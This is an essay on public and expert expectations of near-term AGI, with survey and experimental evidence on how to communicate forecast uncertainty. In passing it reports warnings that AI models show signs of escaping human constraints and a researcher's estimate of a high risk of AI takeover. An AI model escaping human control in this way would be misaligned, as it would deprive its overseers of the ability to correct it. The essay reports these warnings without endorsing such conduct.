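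None of this shows whether AGI is near or far away, because people can be right or wrong whether or not their friends or salaries influence their beliefs. Motives matter only when the listener has to rely on the speaker's word. When OpenAI publishes a mathematical proof in a form that a computer can check, anyone with the right software can verify it, however much the company hopes to earn from the publicity. Outsiders can't check the evidence Anthropic removed from METR's report, so listeners still have to decide whom to trust about it.

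## How the public and institutions have responded

Many Americans find rapid AI progress plausible. In August 2026, about two in five expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. But only one worker in twenty thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their own job by then.

### What Americans and Anthropic's staff expect by 2030

Both figures come from *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), which compared the American public with Anthropic's staff. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 US adults, and Anthropic asked mostly the same questions of 1,334 of its employees, from every department.

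According to Park (2026), *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, respondents said when they thought AI would be able to do each of eight tasks as well as a skilled expert. The tasks ranged from writing everyday emails to making a Nobel-level discovery. Respondents had to judge only what would be technically possible, whether or not anyone would use AI for it.

| Expectation or experience | US public | Anthropic staff |
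|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| With AI, a task takes me a quarter of the time or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do but disagreed about how fast it would improve. They also had different experiences of using it, as the last row shows.

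The Nobel question is a better test of whether people disagree about AI itself than the questions about their own work, because everyone judged the same task. IT之家's *Anthropic内部调查* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, notes that American workers are more likely than Anthropic's staff to do physical or service work. People in skilled trades, production and transport expected AI to take over the smallest share of their jobs. A roofer could agree with every forecast made at Anthropic and still say that AI won't be able to do 80% of her work by 2030.

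Anthropic's staff also have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before their release. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon et al., 2026) reports that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, thinks the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its employees may be seeing what others will see later. Many Anthropic employees probably also expected rapid progress before they joined.

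The poll of the public has some weaknesses. Morning Consult used an online panel that people sign up for, which leaves out adults who don't use the internet. Between 12 and 21% of the public answered "don't know", depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues excluded those answers. Counting them lowers the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery from 39% to between 31 and 34%. Anthropic's employees had no "don't know" option, though they could skip questions. These weaknesses don't come close to explaining a gap of 52 points.

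Morning Consult repeated the survey with 7,613 adults in late September, and the share expecting a Nobel-level discovery rose to 44%, the largest change on any question. Both surveys came before the AI-written proofs of October and November, so neither measures the public's reaction to them.

Americans and Anthropic's staff seem to reason about jobs in much the same way. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. Most of Anthropic's staff expected US unemployment, then 4.2%, to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected about 8% or less. Sacher and colleagues conclude that the groups disagree mainly about what AI will be able to do, and much less about what would follow from it.

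They also put each person's answers into Anthropic's model of the economy. The median American's answers implied that US output would grow by 5.4% in 2030, more than twice the 2.2% growth in 2025, and the median employee's implied 17.1%. Nobody in either group had forecast these growth rates, and many might have rejected them if asked.

### When the public expected AI sooner than the experts

Eight years earlier, the public had been the group that expected AI to surpass most people sooner. In 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans how likely it was that machines would be able to do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median answers, reported in GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence*, were 54% by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068.

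Zhang and Dafoe combined these answers using the method that Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers. The public's forecast was a 50% chance of such machines by 2026, while the forecast of the researchers, surveyed in 2016, was a 50% chance by 2061. Americans with a degree in computer science or engineering were slightly more cautious than other Americans, but still expected the machines much sooner than the researchers did.

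The public can't have based this estimate on language models like ChatGPT, which came out four years later. Some people may have had no idea and answered "about fifty-fifty", so the median of 54% could partly reflect guessing.

Zhang and Dafoe considered whether the difference arose because the researchers had been asked about a different definition, machines that outperform people at every task. They thought this unlikely, partly because an earlier pilot survey had produced similar results with what they describe as the researchers' definition. But the pilot asked about AI with "the intelligence of an average human being", which is a much lower standard than the researchers' definition. The pilot shows that Americans also expected AI of average human ability fairly soon, but not how they would have answered the researchers' question.

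By 2026 the order had reversed in two comparisons. Anthropic's staff expected faster progress than the public, and members of the public on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to manage day-long tasks seven years later than the panel's experts did. These results are poor evidence that the public has become more sceptical since 2018, because the questions and the experts differ. Zhang and Dafoe compared the public with researchers who had published at academic conferences, many of whom worked at universities, whereas Anthropic's employees all work for one company that is trying to build very capable AI. In 2023, the median American in the Sentience Institute's survey still expected human-level AI within five years.

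### Sweden, and the effect of wording

A Swedish survey from 2024 found much more doubt. For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 took part. They asked whether AI would lead to computers or robots that could perform all types of jobs as well as humans. About 72% answered that it would not, while 13% expected it within ten years and 20% within fifteen.

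These people didn't dismiss AI in general. About 83% expected it to lead to major medical breakthroughs, most of them within ten years. Sweden also adopts new technology early by European standards, so unfamiliarity with computers probably doesn't explain the doubt about jobs.

The Swedish and American results look contradictory, but much of the contrast could come from the questions.

| Survey | What respondents judged | How they answered | Result |
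|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2018 | Machines do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person | A percentage chance for each of three years | Median of 54% by 2028 |
| Sweden, 2024 | Computers or robots do all types of jobs as well as humans | Will or will not, then a date | 72% "will not" |
| US, 2026 | AI can make a Nobel-level discovery | By when, or "don't know" | 39% by 2030 |

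Suppose a woman thinks there is a 40% chance that AI will ever do every job as well as people. In the 2018 survey, she could have given a probability of up to 40% for 2068, and her answer would have counted as substantial belief. In the Swedish survey, she would probably have chosen "will not", since she thinks that outcome is more likely, and the published results would have listed her under "never".

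The word "all" in the Swedish question also matters. Someone who expects AI to replace accountants and lorry drivers, but can't imagine it replacing priests, has to answer "will not", though she could still give a high number if asked about "almost all" tasks. Fors Connolly and colleagues suspect that asking about jobs made their respondents more sceptical, as it seems to have done with AI researchers.

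In the same survey, about 34% of respondents expected AI to lead to superintelligent machines beyond human control, while only 28% expected computers or robots that could do every job as well as humans. Some people might consistently expect the first but not the second, for example if they imagine a machine that can outwit a government but can't do manual work such as cutting hair. Others probably thought of films when answering one question and their own workplace when answering the other. A pollster could accurately report either that a third of Swedes expect superintelligence or that nearly three quarters don't expect AI to match people at every job.

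GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of public opinion research, describes AI as a "varied and shifting concept". A person surveyed in 2018 may have pictured a robot from a film, while one surveyed in 2026 may have been thinking of a chatbot she uses. Their answers may not be comparable even if the question was worded identically.

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*, which includes a survey of 5,410 American adults from August 2024, found experts far more positive than the public about AI, including its effect on jobs. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Pew's Eileen Yam said the public is growing more apprehensive and fears that AI will erode human abilities and that nobody can control it. A person can dislike AI because she expects it to become powerful soon or because it gives bad answers, so a poll of attitudes alone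 can't show how soon people expect powerful AI.

### What happens when people hear a date

Experiments can test whether a forecast changes people's minds, whereas polls record what they already believe. In the experiment closest to the subject of near-term AI, by Menon and Zhang, participants read that AI would replace workers by 2026, 2030 or 2060, or were given no date. The research draws on construal level theory, which holds that people think about distant events abstractly and near ones concretely. If the theory applied here, the 2026 forecast should have felt the most real and caused the most alarm.

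After reading, the 2,440 participants estimated when AI would automate their own jobs and other people's, and rated their confidence in those estimates. They then rated their worry about losing their jobs and their support for limits on automation, more funding for AI research, retraining and a universal basic income.

| Outcome | Effect of reading a forecast |
|---|---|
| Expected date of automation | Slightly earlier, with no meaningful change overall |
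| Concern about technological unemployment | A modest increase when all three dates are combined |
| Worry about job loss, by date | A significant increase only for 2060 |
| Support for policies | No change |

UC Merced's press release says at one point that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but Menon and Zhang's published summary doesn't support this.

The number of participants limits what the experiment could detect. If the four groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. For a yes-or-no question with opinion evenly split, a comparison between two groups of that size would miss a true difference of five percentage points more than half the time. Combining the three groups that read a date makes the comparison with the control group more sensitive, which may be why that comparison showed a modest effect. The date therefore probably made no large difference,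 but the experiment can't rule out a small one.

The odd result for 2060 could be chance, so it may not need a psychological explanation. Even if no date affected worry, at least one of three separate tests would look significant up to about 14% of the time.

Some coverage overstated the results. ScienceBlog reported in *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* that Americans were "not losing sleep" over AI, and UC Merced titled its release "People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI". But the experiment measured whether a forecast made people more worried. A participant who was already very anxious about AI, and stayed just as anxious after reading the forecast, would have contributed to the same finding.

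With less than a month of 2026 left, AI has not replaced nurses or teachers, so people who ignored the forecast with the nearest date also turned out to be right. Their reaction to it can't show how they would respond to a better forecast.

### What happens when people hear how many jobs

*Expecting job replacement by GenAI* (Aoki, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment for the Bank for International Settlements in which expert estimates changed people's beliefs. This seems to contradict Menon and Zhang. The participants were full-time employees in the United States and Japan, mostly in office, engineering and creative jobs, surveyed in May and June 2024.

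The analysis covers 2,399 Americans and 1,726 people in Japan. They first guessed what percentage of current jobs generative AI would replace within one, five and ten years. The median guesses were 10%, 20% and 30%. One group then read that a well-known study put the figure at 14%, and another read 47%. Everyone then guessed again.

Aoki and colleagues measured how far people moved their guesses toward an expert figure for each percentage point between that figure and their first guess. For the ten-year guess, Americans moved by 0.07 points and people in Japan by 0.11. One passage of the paper treats these decimals as whole percentage points, which makes the effect look a hundred times larger. Reading an expert figure of 47% instead of 14%, a difference of 33 points, raised an American's ten-year guess by only about 2 points (33 × 0.07) and a Japanese employee's by less than 4.

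About 46% of the Americans and 59% of the people in Japan didn't change their ten-year guess. About a fifth of the Americans moved their one-year guess away from the expert figure. People changed their ten-year guesses more than their one-year guesses, probably because they felt less sure about the distant future or assumed the experts were describing it.

On the ten-year question, Americans who were unsure of their first guess moved it by about 0.15 points for every point of disagreement, while confident Americans moved theirs by about 0.05. Americans who used generative AI privately also moved less than others. These smaller changes could reflect what people had already learned from experience, but they could also reflect stubbornness.

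Despite their apparent conflict, both experiments are consistent with the public giving a little weight to a brief, anonymous expert forecast. Aoki and colleagues asked each person for a number before and after, which can reveal a change of two points. Menon and Zhang compared different people with one another, so a change that small would have been hard to detect, but their participants also moved slightly towards expecting earlier automation.

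The messages also differed. Aoki and colleagues gave a share of jobs without a date, whereas Menon and Zhang gave only a date. Aoki and colleagues also changed what their expert figures meant. The original studies estimated how many jobs were exposed to automation, which could include jobs that AI merely changes, but participants read that AI could replace those jobs.

In Japan, people who slightly raised their estimates also became more willing to use generative AI at work. In the United States, people who raised theirs did not, but they expected weaker short-term demand for their own jobs, especially if they were highly educated. Neither experiment followed participants beyond the survey, so nobody knows whether they still held their new views a month later, or how hearing the same forecast from many people over several years would affect them.

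### Governments, economists and the press in 2026

In July 2026, more than 200 economists, executives and researchers signed an open letter about AI's economic effects, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's new research maps three wildly different futures for the AI economy* (2026). They urged policymakers to study AI's likely effects and set up guardrails before a transformation "larger than the Industrial Revolution". The signatories included the economists Joseph Stiglitz, Paul Krugman and Daron Acemoglu and the investors Eric Schmidt and Reid Hoffman.

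The letter is hard to dismiss as one industry's advertising because its signatories have such different interests. But a person could sign it whether they expect AGI in 2028 or 2060, because research and guardrails take years to prepare.

In November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). The AI Futures Project gives AI a 35 to 65% chance of outperforming top experts by the end of December 2027, about a month after his deadline.

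Guterres could want a framework quickly without accepting that forecast. A government that saw only a 10% chance of such AI within a few years could still think the danger serious enough to prepare for, just as a town may build a wall against a flood it doesn't expect in any given year. Calls for regulation are therefore weak evidence of when officials privately expect such AI to arrive.

*Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay the same month called *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that leading models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. According to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (November 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

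The Chinese Communist Party has no reason to advertise American products, so its essay in *Qiushi* is hard to explain for critics who regard such warnings as a way to sell American AI. The Party may have other motives, such as justifying tighter control of AI at home or gaining influence over international rules. The essay also isn't a law, and its warning about survival doesn't commit the Party to a date.

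Paul Christiano, a researcher and pioneer of training AI with human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". Forbes Australia reported this in November under a headline about a "three-year alarm bell". Geoffrey Hinton said at the same event that superintelligence was closer than people had expected and that nobody knew how to keep it under control.

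Christiano's sentence about three years is easy to misread. He was describing a risk of AI takeover, which is a different event from AI matching people at most work, and "high" could mean 20% to one listener and 70% to another. Someone who heard only the headline might think he had predicted a takeover by November 2029. Listeners who remember Hinton's forecast about radiologists may also discount Christiano's timing, although Hinton's forecast has no bearing on it.

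American legislators have heard very different accounts of AI. Daniel Kokotajlo has testified to the Senate, and so has Rinehart, who compared AI with the slow electrification of factories.

Other responses have been openly dismissive. Serazio views extinction warnings as marketing, and a listener who accepts that view has little reason to examine the forecasts themselves. Gary Marcus engages with the forecasts more directly and has ruled out AGI in 2027. People can check his prediction at the end of that year if they agree by then on what counts as AGI.

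## Stating a near-term forecast without sounding alarmist

A forecaster is alarmist if they express more certainty, danger or urgency than their evidence supports. "AI will outsmart us all by 2030" is alarmist if the speaker privately thinks there is a 25% chance of it. "AI may become quite capable in time" would also mislead people, because they couldn't tell that the speaker sees a 25% chance of something enormous within about four years. A good statement makes the speaker's belief clear, even to listeners who disagree.

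Psychologists have studied how people react to uncertain figures and frightening warnings, but mostly about subjects other than AI, such as unemployment, climate change, COVID-19 and icy roads. Menon and Zhang's experiment on AI varied the date in the forecast, but not how certain it sounded or what it advised people to do. Applying the other findings to AI therefore takes some guesswork.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

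Experts often worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531. In one experiment, some people read that 1,484,000 people in the UK were unemployed. Others also read a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read the single figure and a sentence saying it was uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower.

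The table shows the average effects across the four online experiments, relative to people who read only the single figure. Effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers normally vary.

| What people read beside the figure | Change in trust in the figure | Change in trust in its source |
|---|---|---|
| A numerical range | −0.15 | −0.03 |
| A sentence saying that the figure is uncertain | −0.55 | −0.21 |

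If the answers follow a bell curve, an effect of −0.55 means that about 71% of the people who read no caveat trusted the figure more than the average person who read the vague sentence did. The share is 56% when the comparison is with the average person who read the range, and it would be 50% if the range had no effect.

When an article on the BBC website gave unemployment as 3.9% "(between 3.7% and 4.1%)", readers noticed the uncertainty but trusted the figure and the statisticians as much as other readers did. In an experiment on migration, people who disliked immigration trusted the figures less to begin with, but a range didn't affect them any differently. The word "estimated" or "around" on its own didn't make people think the figures were less certain. A forecaster who writes that AGI "is estimated to arrive in 2034" therefore probably conveys no doubt.

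All of these figures described the present, and people might react differently to uncertainty about the future. Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, asked 2,309 British adults about COVID-19 deaths in May 2020. Some read a forecast of about 591 deaths a day for the coming week, and some of those also read a range of 371 to 1,081. Although the range was wide, it made no significant difference to their trust in the forecast or the forecasters. A vague caveat lowered trust in the number but not in the people who produced it.

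The evidence is mixed. In a larger study of 10,519 people in 12 countries, Kerr and colleagues found that giving a range slightly lowered trust in the figure but did not significantly lower trust in its source. They also cite an earlier experiment in which people who read a range for future COVID-19 deaths expressed less trust in scientists generally. And a forecast for next week is much easier to accept than one for an event in 2034 that may not happen at all. Giving a range probably lowers trust in a forecaster only a little, but neither set of experiments found that it raises trust, so the main reason to give one is that it is accurate.

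### What people hear in "likely"

Many people prefer "likely" to "70%" because a number can sound falsely precise. But one listener may take "likely" to mean at least 50% and another at least 75%, as *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* points out, and neither has any reason to notice the misunderstanding.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, tried to solve this problem by defining terms such as "very likely", which means a chance of more than 90% in its reports. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, showed sentences from an IPCC report to 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois, who gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the writers could have meant by each one. The table shows how often a volunteer's whole range fell within the IPCC's definition.

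| Term | IPCC definition | Ranges that fit, without the definitions | Ranges that fit, with the definitions available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | More than 90% | 3% | 6% |
| Likely | More than 66% | 8% | 16% |
| Unlikely | Less than 33% | 9% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Less than 10% | 5% | 8% |

This test is strict, since someone who took "very likely" to mean 85 to 95% would fail it. But the volunteers' single best estimates also tended to be too close to 50%. *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world* (Budescu, Por and colleagues, 2014) found the same tendency in 24 countries and 17 languages. A forecaster who says "very likely" to mean 95%, or "very unlikely" to mean 5%, will usually sound less sure than she is.

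Readers understand probability words better when the numbers appear beside them. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, gave 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports, which assign official numerical ranges to these words. When the sentence included the numbers, as in "very unlikely (05–20%)", people's ranges overlapped with the official one by 66% on average, compared with 32% when they saw only the words. A link to a table of definitions and a pop-up box both helped much less. In one of Budescu's studies, according to Wintle and colleagues, people opened a link to the definitions only one time in eight. A forecaster should put the number in the sentence itself, because most people won't look for it in a footnote.

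Describing a probability in words also lets a speaker choose the tone while appearing only to report the odds. Someone who gives AGI a 25% chance by 2030 could honestly call it "unlikely", which suggests that listeners can ignore it, or "a serious possibility", which suggests that they should worry. Giving the 25% as well makes it harder to mislead people with either phrase.

### Frightening people, and being wrong

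Frightening messages work better than many people assume. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined results from 248 samples totalling about 27,000 people. It found that frightening messages moved attitudes, intentions and behaviour in the intended direction by about 0.29 standard deviations on average, compared with milder messages or none. This is a fairly small effect. It was larger when the message told people what they could do about the danger, but messages without such advice still had some effect. The paper found no circumstances in which fear backfired.

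*Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors* describes critics who think that fear makes people defensive and helps only in rare cases. Fear may also change people's minds without changing what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, a review of 54 articles, found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. But only one of the studies measured whether people got vaccinated, and in that study fear made no difference.

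These results are hard to apply to AI because most health warnings come with an obvious remedy. A person frightened of tetanus can get vaccinated in an afternoon, but a person frightened of AGI can't do anything nearly as effective. The research gives little reason to think that people would reject an AI forecast because it frightened them, and even less to think that fear would lead them to do something useful unless the speaker could suggest what to do.

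A frightening forecast can also turn out to be wrong, which may make people ignore the next one. In LeClerc and Joslyn's *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015), people repeatedly decided whether to salt a town's roads, using a forecast of the night's lowest temperature and a computer's advice, which was sometimes a false alarm. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*, 354 people took part, and false alarms moderately affected their willingness to take precautions. Participants followed the advice more often and made better decisions when the forecast included the probability of freezing.

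Volcano warnings raise the same problem with higher stakes. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) notes that people stop responding to alerts mainly when they hear each one as a prediction that an eruption will happen. It recommends describing an alert as a sign of higher risk, as fire services do with their danger ratings. It also gives reasons to issue warnings. People later judged that the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière, a Caribbean volcano, was justified even though no major eruption followed. Officials who failed to warn people before the eruptions of Ontake (Japan, 2014) and Whakaari (New Zealand, 2019) faced lasting criticism.

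If a forecaster makes eight unrelated predictions and each has a 25% chance of coming true, about six will fail. People who heard her say that all eight events "will" happen would count six false alarms and probably stop listening, while those who heard "25%" each time could see that she was right about the odds. This works only if she gives the number beforehand, because afterwards it sounds like an excuse. When a warning does fail, *False alarms and near misses* (UCL Warning Research Centre, 2023) recommends being open about it to reduce scepticism.

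AI forecasters rarely get to make eight comparable predictions. Most people will remember only one date from each forecaster, so the wording of that prediction matters a great deal.

### The year in the title of *AI 2027*

The title of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known recent example of a misread date. The team wrote a detailed story because they found most claims about the future frustratingly vague. They described it as one of many possible futures and gave it two endings, one more hopeful than the other.

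The year in AI 2027 was Kokotajlo's median forecast for AGI when work began on the first draft. Two months before publication, his median moved to 2028, and Lifland's was even later. The most likely single year was still 2027, but neither man thought AGI would probably arrive that soon.

Many readers took the title as a prediction anyway. On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the introduction saying that they didn't know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their most likely year, and that their medians were somewhat later. Some weeks later, the business magazine Inc. still ran a headline that began "AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027". The headline turned the most likely year into a firm prediction and replaced the arrival of AGI with the end of humanity, which happens in only one of the endings.

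In a smaller mistake, four news outlets attributed results based on Lifland's assumptions to Kokotajlo. The AI Futures Project had set its website to use Lifland's assumptions by default and explained this in the corner of the page. The project responded by making Kokotajlo's assumptions the default, and it acknowledged that it hadn't reported its old medians very prominently.

Journalists made errors, but the authors had made those errors easy to make. Far more people see a title than read a note, and a correction seven months later can't reach everyone who has already repeated the year. Including dates did make the story's predictions checkable, which is why Lifland and Kokotajlo could later grade those for 2025. A title without a date would have caused less confusion but been impossible to test. A subtitle such as "one plausible path, with our median a year or more later" might have prevented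 some of the misunderstanding while keeping the date.

The same group took a similar risk in November 2026, when Lifland and colleagues subtitled their forecast "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". In the text, they say that a superhuman AI researcher will *likely* arrive in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development by much. Someone who sees only the subtitle will miss both qualifications. If 2027 ends without such a system, many people will call the forecast a false alarm, even though it allowed for that outcome.

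### What to include

The experiments most strongly support stating the probability as a number in the same sentence as the date. One number isn't enough, though, because someone who says "25% by 2030" might expect AGI in 2032 or think it will probably never happen. Adding the median and the chance that AGI arrives much later, or never, shows how wide the forecast is.

The speaker should also define the event that the number refers to. She should name the ability, such as outperforming top professionals in every desk job, and say whether she means that such an AI will exist or that most employers will be using it.

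None of these experiments tested what happens when forecasters say whose estimate they are giving and what they stand to gain. The argument for disclosing this is that many listeners already distrust sources that have something to gain. If listeners know exactly what the speaker's interest is, they can decide how much to discount the forecast, and they won't feel deceived by learning later that the speaker owns shares.

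It also helps to state the date separately from the danger. Suppose a speaker gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2030 and thinks that, if it does, there is a 10% chance that it causes a catastrophe. She then puts the chance of both at 2.5% (0.25 × 0.10), but if she doesn't separate the two estimates, listeners may think she puts the chance of catastrophe at 25%. They may also reject a reasonable date because they can't accept the catastrophe, or reject a reasonable estimate of the danger because they can't accept the date.

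A speaker can help listeners judge her forecast by mentioning the best argument against it, provided that argument could really change the predicted date. For example, she might say that AGI could take longer because AI may not be able to learn a job from experience. Saying that nobody can predict the future doesn't help, because it applies to every forecast.

Saying what evidence would change her mind is useful for the same reason. People should be able to check that evidence within a year or two, and it should be able to move her date earlier or later. The AI Futures group promised to revise its forecasts in both directions and has done so.

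Finally, the speaker should suggest something to do that makes sense at the probability she has given. A precaution is worth its cost if

chance of the event × what the precaution would save > cost of the precaution

A plan that costs $10 million and would save $100 million if AGI arrives by 2030 is worth paying for at any probability above 10%. Someone who puts the probability at 25% can therefore support the plan without claiming that AGI is certain. The same forecast wouldn't justify a precaution that costs $80 million and would also save $100 million, because that would need a probability above 80%. The savings are usually very hard to estimate, but the rule shows why a person can take a 25% chance seriously without making drastic changes to their life.

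### One forecast for three listeners

The hypothetical forecaster introduced at the beginning gives AI a 25% chance of outperforming top professionals in every desk job by the end of 2030. Suppose she also works for a company that sells AI software and owns shares in it.

A forecaster might give a 25% chance that AI will outperform most people at certain kinds of work by 2030. If she tells people that "AI will outsmart us all by 2030", she misstates her forecast. "Will" makes the 25% chance sound like a certainty. "Outsmart" suggests a contest and doesn't name a measurable ability. "Us all" seems to include surgeons and plumbers, whose work her forecast doesn't cover.

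To a relative who is studying accounting, she could say:

> "I think there's about a one in four chance that by the end of 2030, AI will be better than top professionals at every kind of desk job. I'd call it fifty-fifty by the end of 2034, with a one in five chance that it happens after 2045 or never. That's my own guess, and I work for a company that sells AI, so I may be biased. AI still doesn't learn on the job the way a new employee does, and if that's hard to fix, my dates are probably too early. I wouldn't drop your course over this, but I'd get good at using the tools and try to keep some savings."

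"One in four" sounds more natural in conversation than "25%" and means the same. The advice is easy to follow, and most of it would be sensible even if AI stopped improving tomorrow. The speaker doesn't mention human extinction, because her relative is deciding about a career and she hasn't made a forecast about extinction.

A journalist may use only one sentence of what she says, so the first one has to be fair by itself:

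> "I put the chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every desk occupation at 25% by the end of 2030 and 50% by the end of 2034. I also see a 20% chance that it happens after 2045 or never. These are my personal estimates, and I own shares in a company that sells AI. They cover what AI will be able to do, not how dangerous it would be. The best argument against my forecast is that AI does well on tests but much worse in real jobs. If that gap keeps growing through 2027, I'll move my dates later, and if it closes, I'll move them earlier."

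She should also offer a headline, since someone else at the newspaper may write it without having heard the interview. "Forecaster sees 25% chance of AI beating top office professionals by 2030" is less exciting than the Inc. headline, but it is short enough to print and she could defend it in 2031. If the journalist asks for the most likely year for AGI, she can say 2030, but she should immediately add that it will probably take longer. Otherwise readers will take 2030 as her prediction, as many did with 2027 after reading *AI 2027*.

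A legislator needs to know what to do about the forecast:

> "I estimate a 25% chance that AI will outperform top professionals in every desk occupation by the end of 2030, a 50% chance by the end of 2034, and a 20% chance that this happens after 2045 or never. I own shares in an AI company, and some forecasters without that interest expect it much later than I do. Even if I'm right about the date, employers may take decades to adopt it. So I'd ask the labour department to draft a plan now for a sharp rise in office unemployment, rather than ask you to pass laws as if my forecast were certain. I'd also ask the department to review the plan every six months against hiring figures and independent tests of AI. The plan should be ready to use if hiring in the most exposed jobs falls quickly, and the reviews can become less frequent if the tests show that progress has stalled."

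Sarma and colleagues give two reasons to present forecasts to governments in this way. Military planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely one is, and governments could prepare for AGI the same way. Forecasts also tend to go unused because officials can't tell from a bare probability whether anything they do would make a difference. The forecaster's plan could affect how many people lose their homes if AGI arrives early, even though it wouldn't affect the arrival date.

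The forecaster gives all three listeners the same probabilities but changes the vocabulary, order and advice to suit each one. If she told her relative "don't worry, it's a long way off" and the legislator "we have four years", at least one of them would have good reason to feel misled.

Two replies come up often enough to prepare for. To "people have always said that", she could answer:

> "Some have, and a lot of their dates have passed, which is one reason I'm saying 25% and not 90%. But we now have yearly measurements of what AI can do, which most of those people didn't have. You can check next year's measurements and see whether my forecast still looks right."

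To "they only want to sell it", she could answer:

> "Some of them do, and I own shares myself, so I'm not asking you to take my word for it. It's better to look at what people with nothing to sell have found, especially when they disagree with the companies. If you think a salesman would say this whether or not it was true, you can ignore him, but his saying it isn't evidence that he's wrong."

Both answers begin by agreeing with the true part of the objection. Neither proves that the forecast is right, and she shouldn't expect a few sentences to do that.

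### When a calm tone misleads

Someone who tries not to sound alarmist may say less than they believe. Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013) made this argument about climate scientists in *Climate Change Prediction*. They reviewed past projections and concluded that scientists had underestimated the effects of warming more often than they had exaggerated them. They argued that scientists value restraint and so ask for stronger evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a dull one, a tendency they called erring on the side of "least drama".

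AI researchers have similar reasons to hold back, since a dramatic forecast can make a careful person look foolish. The forecasters who gave AI a 2.3% chance of an Olympiad gold medal by 2025 may have been avoiding drama, or they may have misjudged the technology. But some people who work on AI have friends, employers and readers who reward them for predicting early dates, so the climate research can't show which way AI forecasts lean overall.

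Small amounts of caution can add up. Suppose a researcher believes there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2030. She tells her colleagues 40% because 60% feels embarrassing. Her institute's press officer writes that AGI by 2030 is "possible", and a reader takes that to mean about 10%. Nobody has told an outright lie, but the reader now thinks AGI by 2030 is very unlikely, while the researcher thinks it will probably happen.

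Some forecasters choose to be blunt. Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that if a superhuman AI researcher is coming in 2027, it is "incredibly urgent" to pause or substantially slow the development of the most advanced AI. They think companies aren't on track to make such a system share human aims, and that China could probably steal the method for training it. A calm report of their dates that left out the call to pause or slow development would misrepresent them. Because they make the urgency conditional on the 2027 date, a reader who doubts that date can see which part of the argument to reject.

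Mowshowitz is at least as blunt. He titled his November post "Quickly, There's No Time", and he says that any plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is not a good plan. Yet he puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and calls it realistic "although unlikely" that people will lose control of the future that year. He also tells readers to prepare for nothing of the kind happening in 2027, because a plan that works only if AI arrives early is also a bad plan. A writer can therefore use alarming language and still state the odds clearly, but people who see only the title won't learn them.

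Research on fear gives some support to people who favor blunt warnings, since Tannenbaum and colleagues found no sign that frightening people backfires. Research on false alarms gives them reason for caution, because a vivid prediction that fails will be easy to remember. Which matters more depends on how likely the event is and how much people could do about it in time. If AGI in 2027 is close to an even bet and governments could still make it safer, great harm could follow if people ignore a warning because it was too polite. If the chance is 2%, a blunt warning is more likely to make people pay less attention in 2035, when they may need to listen.

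A speaker can check her tone by comparing what she says in public with what she tells close colleagues. If she tells them the chance of AGI is 60% but tells a newspaper that it is "conceivable", she is understating her view. She is being alarmist if she tells the newspaper that AGI is coming after giving her colleagues a figure of 25%.

Researchers could also test the two styles by giving one group a calm version of a forecast and another group a frightening version, both stating a 25% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. They could then ask what probability each group remembers, how much each trusts the speaker, and whether anyone has acted on the forecast a month later. Asking the same people again in 2031 would be worthwhile, particularly if AGI hasn't arrived.
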